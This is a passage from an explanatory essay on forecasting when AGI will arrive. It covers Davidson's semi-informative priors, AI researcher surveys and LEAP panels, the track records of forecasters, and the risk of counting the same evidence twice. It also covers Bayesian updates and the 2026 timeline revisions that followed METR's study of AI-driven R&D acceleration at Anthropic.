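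"Not much lower" understates the gap for the later dates. Going from 13% to 50% multiplies the odds by nearly seven, and going from 20% to two thirds multiplies them by eight. To justify those increases, the evidence about AI would have to be seven or eight times more probable if Karnofsky's dates were right than if they were wrong. That requirement is substantial but achievable, and far smaller than the hundredfold gap that comes from counting centuries.

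The argument works well against people who say that AI researchers will go on failing because they have failed for decades. A few decades is a short time for an ambitious scientific goal. According to Davidson, anyone who in 2020 put the prior probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have thought from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, because the failures alone could not justify so low a number.

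The argument has less force against people who did think that. With a first-trial probability of 1/3000 and calendar-year trials, the prior for 2036 was 0.5%, and raising it to even 10% would mean multiplying the odds by about 20. Such a sceptic might still concede that a serious scientific field had at least a 5% chance of success in its first 50 years. Open Philanthropy calculates that this implies at least 1% by 2036 and 7% by 2100. Someone who rejects the 5% minimum disagrees with Karnofsky about the first-trial probability, the input for which Davidson had the weakest evidence.

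### What the prior is good for in 2026

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists as one of the framework's weaknesses that its near-term probabilities were too high, because it ignored how far AI systems then were from AGI. Davidson had suggested a simple correction for people who felt sure that AGI would not arrive by 2025. They could count the years until then as failures in advance, which lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Those years have now passed without AGI, so the 8% is out of date even under his own framework, although compute has grown faster than his cautious forecast.

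The evidence that the prior leaves out now probably favors an earlier arrival of AGI. Davidson's imaginary forecaster, isolated since 1956, would not know that AIs complete software tasks that take people hours, or that METR thinks they are speeding up AI research. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and calendar-year trials, this person would give AGI an even chance of arriving within the next 370 years. Anyone with access to the news would be mistaken to adopt that forecast. Davidson says that such a prior is useless for predicting the next iPhone's release once Apple has announced the date. Forecasters can learn much more from measurements of AI capability than from a count of years, though these measurements are much less conclusive than an announcement.

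The prior still shows how strong the other evidence must be to support a given forecast. In the earlier table, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave between 2.6% and 12% by 2036. To reach 50%, a forecaster needs evidence from AI itself that multiplies the odds by 37 if starting from 2.6%, or by seven if starting from 12%. A forecaster who goes straight from a chart to 50% assumes the capability record is that strong without noticing, whereas one who starts from the prior can state that judgement and defend it.

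Updating these priors on the record of AI capabilities can count compute growth twice. The 12% already assumes that compute will grow fast, and much of the recent gain in capability came from that same growth. A forecaster who starts from 12% should therefore update only on how far AI has advanced beyond what someone who knew the compute figures would have expected. The capability record can raise the 2.6% by more, because a calendar-year forecaster has not yet taken the growth in compute into account.

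## Priors from expert judgement

Davidson's isolated forecaster knows little more than how long people have been trying to build AGI. AI researchers know much more, so another way to get a prior is to ask them. But this doesn't explain where the researchers' own probabilities come from, and someone still has to turn their questionnaire answers into a distribution.

### From answers to a curve

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey described here, conducted in October 2023. The question about each milestone had two versions. In the *fixed-years* version, half of the respondents gave the probability that the milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 for one milestone). In the *fixed-probabilities* version, the other half gave the number of years until it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being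 feasible. Each respondent therefore supplied three points on a curve of probability against time.

Grace and her co-authors then fitted a *gamma distribution* to each person's three points. The probability density t years after the survey is proportional to

t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ)

with k and θ chosen separately for each respondent. Two adjustable numbers can't usually match three answers exactly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the example of a respondent who put a milestone at 90% within 150 years, while the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. A gamma distribution also reaches 100% eventually, so it leaves no room for the belief that a milestone may never arrive. However, Adamczewski found that curves matching every answer exactly hardly changed the overall result.

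The method of combining people matters more. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each date:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, which neither of them believes. The combined forecast curve is what someone would get by picking a respondent at random and adopting that person's beliefs. It gives everyone equal weight, however little they have thought about the question.

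Averaging experts' forecast years works badly. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, respondents could choose any year up to 5000. The median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some people chose very late dates and nobody could choose one in the past. The 2023 survey counted "never" as 100 million years, so the mean wait for a 90% chance that machines could do every job was about a million years.

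Another option is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more influence to extreme answers. In Adamczewski's example, one person says 10% and the other says either 1% or 0.1%. Switching from 1% to 0.1% lowers the ordinary average only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but it lowers the geometric mean of the odds, expressed as a probability, from 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger drop is right only if the person who said 0.1% has good grounds for it rather than being overconfident. Adamczewski chose the median probability at each date, with "very low" confidence that this was an improvement.

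### What 2,778 researchers said

Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. According to their 2024 preprint, they had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). They offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that opinions about AI would have little effect on who replied. Even so, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI earlier but were only 84% as likely as average to respond. A perfectly representative sample would therefore probably have given somewhat earlier dates.

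The survey had two milestones for human-level AI. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* (FAOL) arrives when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

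| Milestone | 10% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2022 survey) | 50% chance (2016 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| FAOL | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

Researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Training compute grew fast throughout, so the compute trend alone doesn't explain the sudden change. A likelier cause is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, which showed researchers what that compute could do.

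Wording had an even larger effect. In the combined answers, a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities version and 34 years away in the fixed-years version. The raw answers differed in the same way. When Grace and colleagues asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years. When they asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30%. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

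Researchers also disagreed widely. When Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 at anywhere from 1% to 60%. The philosopher Toby Ord regards disagreement among experts as a reason to hold a broad distribution.

### Sixty-nine years between two similar milestones

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines could presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. If so, full automation of labor (FAOL) can't come after HLMI, and its probability by any date must be at least as high. Yet the survey's median date for FAOL was 69 years later than its median date for HLMI. Separate groups answered the two questions, so no respondent had to contradict themselves. But the groups were random samples of the same researchers,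 so their combined answers should have been consistent.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents might also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

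The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before answering about FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs can remind people of obstacles to automating them. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced very quickly.

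The large gap between the two sets of answers suggests that many researchers had no settled distribution before the survey and worked out an answer when asked, so their answers depended partly on the question. Adamczewski combines the answers for both milestones, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This avoids choosing the more convenient result, but if the wording misled one group, it also mixes a better estimate with a worse one.

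The change between surveys is more trustworthy than the dates. The wording was nearly identical in 2022 and 2023, and the forecasts for both milestones moved earlier. Even in the fixed-years version, the 2023 forecast for HLMI was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast. A bias that affects every edition equally would not alter the direction of change, although it could still make the dates wrong by decades.

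### Using the answers in a model

The simplest way to use a survey as a prior is to take its distribution over dates and update it by Bayes' rule. For example, respondents to the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 passes without HLMI, the probability of HLMI by 2047 becomes (50 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 44%.

The choice of survey question has a large effect on the prior. Answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) give a probability of roughly 50% by about 2050, while answers about full automation of labour (FAOL) give just under 20%, or about a quarter of the odds. Evidence that quadruples the odds would raise the HLMI figure to 80% and the FAOL figure to about 50%. Two modellers who agree completely about the new evidence could therefore publish very different forecasts because they used different questions from the same survey.

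Another approach is to ask experts only for the parts of a model that nobody can measure. Epoch AI did this when it polled its staff about how much text a judge would need to read. Such inputs are hard to infer from a survey of dates. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for HLMI was 24 years away. That implies an effective-compute threshold 13 orders of magnitude above the 2023 level if respondents expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra had, but 24 orders of magnitude above it if they expected tenfold growth. A modeller who wants a prior for the threshold would do better to ask about it directly.

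### Newer panels and crowds

AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, provides a more recent general forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. That survey defined AGI as an AI that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for at most five times the cost.

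The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 80% gives overall probabilities of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050.

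An earlier LEAP question caused a similar problem. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that this misrepresented the answers, because the question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the speed of progress. A panellist could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would not choose "rapid".

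The table compares medians from several groups. The last row comes from a survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety at the Summit on Existential Security.

| Respondents | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | High-level machine intelligence | 2040 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every occupation (FAOL) | 2116 |
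| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AGI | About 2032–2037 for the middle half |

The respondents differ between rows, as well as the definitions. Someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to work on AI safety, so the early dates in the last row partly reflect who enters the field. These respondents have also probably thought about the question more than most, which is a reason to take them seriously, but the survey can't separate the effect of that thought from the effect of who enters the field.

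Forecasters can agree closely on a median date while each remains uncertain. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave artificial superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195. Lifland's corresponding dates were 2028 and 2165.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have revised their AGI timelines more than most. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus estimates fell from 50 years away to five years away, counting from 2025, even for versions of the question that require some robotics.

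### Track records

The early record was mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 survey after ChatGPT's release and judged its 32 predictions of specific milestones "just right" overall. But Grace and colleagues compared 18 of those milestones with their later surveys and found that respondents had moved 15 of them to later dates. Open Philanthropy's analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of compute and research publications. On AI questions, they did better than chance but worse than the site's average on all questions.

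Forecasts of AI progress by the end of 2025 were mostly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. Forecasts for three other benchmarks were also close, but AI scored 20 percentage points higher than expected on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

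Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from a wider range of people with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took between six and 18 months. The table gives some of these forecasts.

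| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Most LEAP panellists | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Most LEAP panellists | AI helps with 4% of work tasks by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
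| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and had chosen which forecasts to highlight, so someone else might have compiled a less one-sided list. But the errors on benchmarks and mathematics are too large for selection to explain.

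These six misses also share a cause. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so forecasts of many quantities were too low. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

The ranking of groups may not last either. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AIs to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while its experts expected this by 2030.

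### What short-range accuracy says about the long range

Good forecasts for next year show that someone can estimate how fast a measured quantity is growing. A timeline also depends on the threshold that quantity must reach, and short-range questions seldom test beliefs about the threshold. In the toy case, forecasters with opposite weights on the thresholds would get identical scores for predicting compute, so we can't tell from the scores whose weights are better.

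The mathematics forecast is an exception because it was about a milestone, not a score. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected this milestone in 2050, 27 years away. They had some idea how fast benchmark scores were rising but greatly overestimated how much further AI had to go. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, partly from expecting a wide gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights, but that gap turned out to be small.

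This is some evidence that experts also place other thresholds too far in the future. But it is only one milestone, and mathematics may suit AI unusually well because people can check a proof much more easily than, say, the management of a company. *Through a Glass Darkly* noted that machines still couldn't fold laundry well by the time they were writing school essays.

The LEAP panel's answers about METR's time horizon show that experts can give a good estimate for the near future while holding a very different belief about later years. In April 2026 the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run rate. But the median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only about one and a quarter doublings, so each doubling would have to take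 more than two years.

The experts may have expected a severe slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. That counts against the panel's estimate for 2026, but someone who expects progress to slow in 2028 could still be right.

Short-range errors are therefore most useful for correcting a forecaster's growth rate. If the researchers' only mistake in 2023 was to expect progress at half its true speed, their forecast of 24 years until HLMI becomes 12 years, and the median moves to 2035. Anyone who makes this correction assumes that the threshold was right and that the faster growth will last for all 12 years.

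### Counting the same evidence twice

Sarma and colleagues call expert surveys, prediction markets and compute models independent approaches, and say that their shared shift towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. But the people involved read much of the same news. In *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was below 24% among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% in December 2024. Later forecasts were much higher, so a good part of the accuracy of the 40% forecast came from that one result.

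In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. After METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them now thought such a system was likely to arrive in 2027. Treating each person's change of mind as separate evidence would count METR's estimate several times.

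Suppose a forecaster would give AGI by some date a 10% chance without having seen any trend data. The odds are 1 to 9. The trend data are four times as probable if AGI will arrive by that date as if it won't, so the odds should rise to 4 to 9, or 31%. An expert who has already made this update reports 31%. If the forecaster takes that figure as a prior and updates on the same data again, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%:

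odds after counting twice = original odds × (likelihood ratio)²

A forecaster can make the same mistake when combining two experts' probabilities. If each expert started at 10% and reached 31% after seeing independent evidence, someone who knew everything they knew should assign 64%. If they had both seen the same chart, the right answer is still 31%. Their stated probabilities are the same in both cases, so the forecaster has to find out what each of them had seen.

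Shared evidence also limits the value of a large sample. If each of N experts has an error with variance s², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the experts' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average of 2,778 experts is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. The confidence interval around the survey's combined forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered. That interval shows how precisely Grace and colleagues measured the average opinion of researchers, but it doesn't measure how close that opinion is to the truth.

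However, experts don't simply copy the charts or one another. Their 2023 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) varied enormously, yet only 10% of the respondents who were asked and answered thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher, so many evidently didn't know what their colleagues believed. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, a gap that is hard to explain by access to different trend data.

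It is also unclear whether researchers were extrapolating. Grace and colleagues asked them what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years. This is close to the 24 years that researchers gave for HLMI, so some of them may have reasoned in a similar way, but it is far below the 93 years they gave for FAOL. Expert answers do contain beliefs that don't come from the trends, but some of those beliefs change by decades depending on how a question is worded.

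The safest way to combine a survey with trend data is to update only on what happened after people answered. For example, a forecaster could start from the October 2023 median, which gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. If they judge the progress since then to be three times as likely if HLMI arrives by 2047 as if it doesn't, their probability rises to 75%. Applying the same factor to a survey from late 2026 would count that progress twice, because its respondents would already know about it.

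Even then, a forecaster might reasonably think that the experts had not updated enough. Todd's scores suggest that many people gave the faster trend too little weight. Suppose that in the earlier example the experts should have quadrupled their odds in response to the trend data, but only doubled them, from 1:9 to 2:9. The forecaster can then double the odds again, to 4:9, and get the correct probability of 31%. But this requires an independent view of how strong the trend evidence is, which experts' dates alone don't supply.

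## How far new trend data should move a forecast

A forecaster who starts from a survey and updates only on later events avoids counting evidence twice, but still has to decide how far each new measurement should move the forecast. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. People with different prior odds all multiply them by this same ratio.

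### A worked update

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that AI capability is growing superexponentially, and another gives it 60%. The table shows the probability each should assign after seeing evidence of different strengths, measured by likelihood ratios. The ratios are invented.

| Likelihood ratio | Forecaster who began at 10% | Forecaster who began at 60% | Gap in percentage points |
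|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 50 |
| 2 | 18% | 75% | 57 |
| 10 | 53% | 94% | 41 |
| 100 | 92% | 99% | 8 |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally probable under both hypotheses, so no amount of it changes the forecast. The next few measurements of AI time horizons may have ratios close to 1, because curves with quite different values of the parameter d give almost the same dates for short horizons.

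Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises both forecasters' probabilities a little but widens the gap between them. The gap shrinks to five percentage points only when the combined ratio reaches about 160, which takes eight independent results with a ratio of 2, or three with a ratio of 10. At one result a quarter, eight results take two years. The probabilities are then close together only because both are near 100%, and the second forecaster's odds are still 13.5 times the first's.

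Forecasters also have to estimate the likelihood ratio themselves, and it depends on which explanations they consider. Suppose researchers find that AI progress has doubled in speed, and that this result had a 50% chance under superexponential growth and a 5% chance under steady exponential growth. The ratio is 10. But growth might also jump once and then continue at a new steady rate. If a forecaster considers a single jump as likely as steady growth, and thinks a jump would produce the doubled speed 45% of the time, the result has a 25% chance when growth isn't superexponential. The ratio falls to 2, and a forecaster who started with a 10% probability of superexponential growth ends at 18% instead of 53%.

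The same arithmetic limits how one-sided updates can be. With a ratio of 10, the first forecaster goes from 10% to 53% if the doubling appears and to 5.5% if it doesn't. Weighted by how likely each outcome was beforehand, these two posteriors average 10%, the original forecast. A forecaster who expects new data to raise or lower their forecast on average should therefore revise it now.

### Three revisions of one forecast

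The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026, so we can see how much of each change came from new measurements. The revisions started from the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. A significant part of that delay came from a change of judgement, as the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before it could do all the coding. One of them, apparently Kokotajlo, wrote in a comment on the project's blog that he was eager for real measurements of that speed-up to compare with the model.

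In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues had new data from METR's revised tasks and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also re-examined the older data points and settled on a shorter doubling time. A new AI prompted Kokotajlo to lower the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder, but that change was a judgement. The group gave a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting automated research sooner than the group did, while noting that many other researchers expected it later.

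Even the new data contained judgements. METR added longer tasks and, as *METR Time Horizons* explains, removed some tasks it considered flawed. A forecaster who uses the revised trend is therefore also accepting METR's opinion of which tasks to count.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared measured progress with their own scenario and estimated that it was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure groups the predictions into categories. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the grouped figure was the better guide, but later data raised it to about 75% by July. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in 2028, and at 75% it arrives in mid-2027.

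The evidence that came out in August about how much AI helps programmers was hard to interpret. METR (2026) had found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19% longer over their tasks with AI. In a later study, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no speed-up, whereas Anthropic's employees had reported a fourfold one.

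Kokotajlo settled on a factor of two. He also chose a doubling time of five months instead of the three and a half that the surveys implied, partly in deference to Lifland and to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had the impression that AI's help was growing more slowly. In the simple uplift calculation, the longer doubling time moves the forecast for the Automated Coder from November 2027 to May 2028.

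The forecast question also changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* clarified that the dates now assumed AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters had given them little thought.

| | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
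|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | Later milestone likely in 2027 |
| Lifland's median | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | Later milestone likely in 2027 |
| Main new data | Starting point | Revised tasks, three newer AIs | Surveys, developer study, revenue | METR's study of Anthropic |
| Main change of judgement | Less help from AI before coding is automated | Shorter required horizon | New anchors, no deliberate slowdown | Less reliance on the August model |

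The first three columns concern the Automated Coder. The November forecast is for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to build, so the last revision was larger than the difference between the dates.

The December revision moved the dates later, but all three revisions in 2026 moved them earlier. If each of the three had been equally likely to move the dates in either direction, all three would have moved them earlier one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasters had been updating too cautiously.

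### What METR found at Anthropic

The November revision came mostly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge.

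METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
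| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers statistical noise, while the second row shows how the result changes when the analyst makes other choices. At 1.1, hardly any acceleration remains. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

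The choice of breakpoint can matter even more. When Anthropic made a similar calculation in April, it found that its index had sped up by a factor of 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 with the break one model later.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR's reasons for crediting AI are mostly secret, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot work out the likelihood ratio for themselves and have to update partly on METR's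 judgement, as they would on an expert's.

The published scores are consistent with the single jump in the worked example. Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's released models alone could show one step up at Claude Mythos and an unchanged rate otherwise, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) stated a prior that Mythos was a substantial jump and that its internal use then sped up research moderately. A jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fit the points quite well. That reading still includes an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's main figure.

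### How much of the speed-up AI caused

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from the measured speed-up that, if AI is responsible, it must be helping researchers far more than the factor of two suggests. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

1. Training compute has not sped up. For effective compute to grow twice as fast, algorithms must therefore be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times.
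2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute for their experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments stays on trend, progress rises with the square root of research labour. Labour must then have risen by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so they need ever more help to keep up the faster pace. After several months, the required factor might be about ten.

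Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12, which fits. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely agreed with METR's findings but came to doubt the second step. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, so that compute has probably grown faster than before. If it grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

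Tadepalli also tests the staff's estimates by asking what they imply. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AIs. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of headcount to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both figures fit a model in which a team's speed rises with the square root of its size. Under that model, a team 50 times larger is about seven times faster, and keeping only 60% of a team slows it by a factor of about 1.3. Making researchers 1.3 times faster would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

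The OpenAI figure is probably too low for this purpose, because it compares the latest AI with the previous year's AI rather than with no AI. It also describes OpenAI, not Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that the true factor is higher, but expects extra compute to explain about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI does. Attributing half of the extra 0.9 to AI would put its contribution at roughly 1.45 times the old pace.

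### Conditioning a model on a surprise

Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, which is about 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. In August, they had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

They dealt with this partly by running the model many times with different inputs, keeping the runs in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate, and looking at when the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in those runs. They also made several simpler extrapolations that did not depend on the full model.

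| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extra speed-up gained with each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

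The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. First, its surviving runs usually have AIs that were better at choosing experiments in September 2026 than the straight-line extrapolation assumes. In the median run, they matched a median researcher. Second, the full model lets automation speed up later progress, which the simple extrapolations leave out. When the forecasters added the condition that AI's contribution had been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates moved later because the surviving runs now had slower growth. Nobody had measured that contribution precisely, so the forecast depended partly on an assumption about the recent past.

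When a forecaster keeps only the model runs that match an unlikely result, small differences between models can greatly change the forecast. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of a model's 1,000 runs (4%) produce the observed speed-up, and that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027 in 30 of those 40. The filtered forecast is then 75%. A second modeller has the same 960 other runs, but only ten of the 40 runs with the speed-up reach the milestone by then, so the filtered forecast is 25%. Filtering has widened the gap between the two forecasts from two percentage points to 50, and neither modeller had any reason to examine the original gap because it was so small.

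Once a result from the tail of a forecaster's prior comes true, the updated forecast depends mainly on which combinations of inputs the forecaster allowed in that tail, and the main body of the prior has little effect. But forecasters usually choose the shape of a distribution to look right near the middle.

A result that was so unlikely under the model is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that the model was sound and saw a 10% chance that it left out something important. If the speed-up had a 4% chance under the sound model and a 30% chance otherwise, the probability that the model is wrong rises from 10% to 45%. These numbers are invented too, but similar ones would also raise that probability. The filtered runs then cover only about 55% of the forecaster's probability, and the forecaster needs another source for the rest.

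Lifland and colleagues evidently saw this, since they looked for the model's mistakes, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusion. They also presented the simple extrapolations alongside the filtered date. These avoid the tail of the old prior, but each assumes that one recent trend will continue to a threshold that somebody had to choose.

Filtering also treats the measurement as exact. Suppose a forecaster's best guess for AI's contribution was 1.2, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is read as a 95% interval, and the same relative uncertainty applies to AI's contribution, the measurement is about as imprecise as the forecaster's prior. The two then deserve nearly equal weight, and the best estimate is about 1.4, not 1.7. The forecaster would have given a contribution of 1.4 or more a 22% chance, so this estimate is not very surprising.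 The calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and it leaves out the redacted evidence, which METR thought was stronger than what it could publish.

Mowshowitz doubts that the result should have surprised anyone. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. In July, Kwa (2026) noted that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and inferred that coding AIs had more than doubled researchers' output, although others at METR disagreed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold. On this view, when forecasters made their large revision in November, they were partly correcting a prior that was already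 out of date in August. Anyone who had already accounted for the earlier evidence should have revised less, because the METR study partly repeats it.

### Which hypothesis the evidence favours

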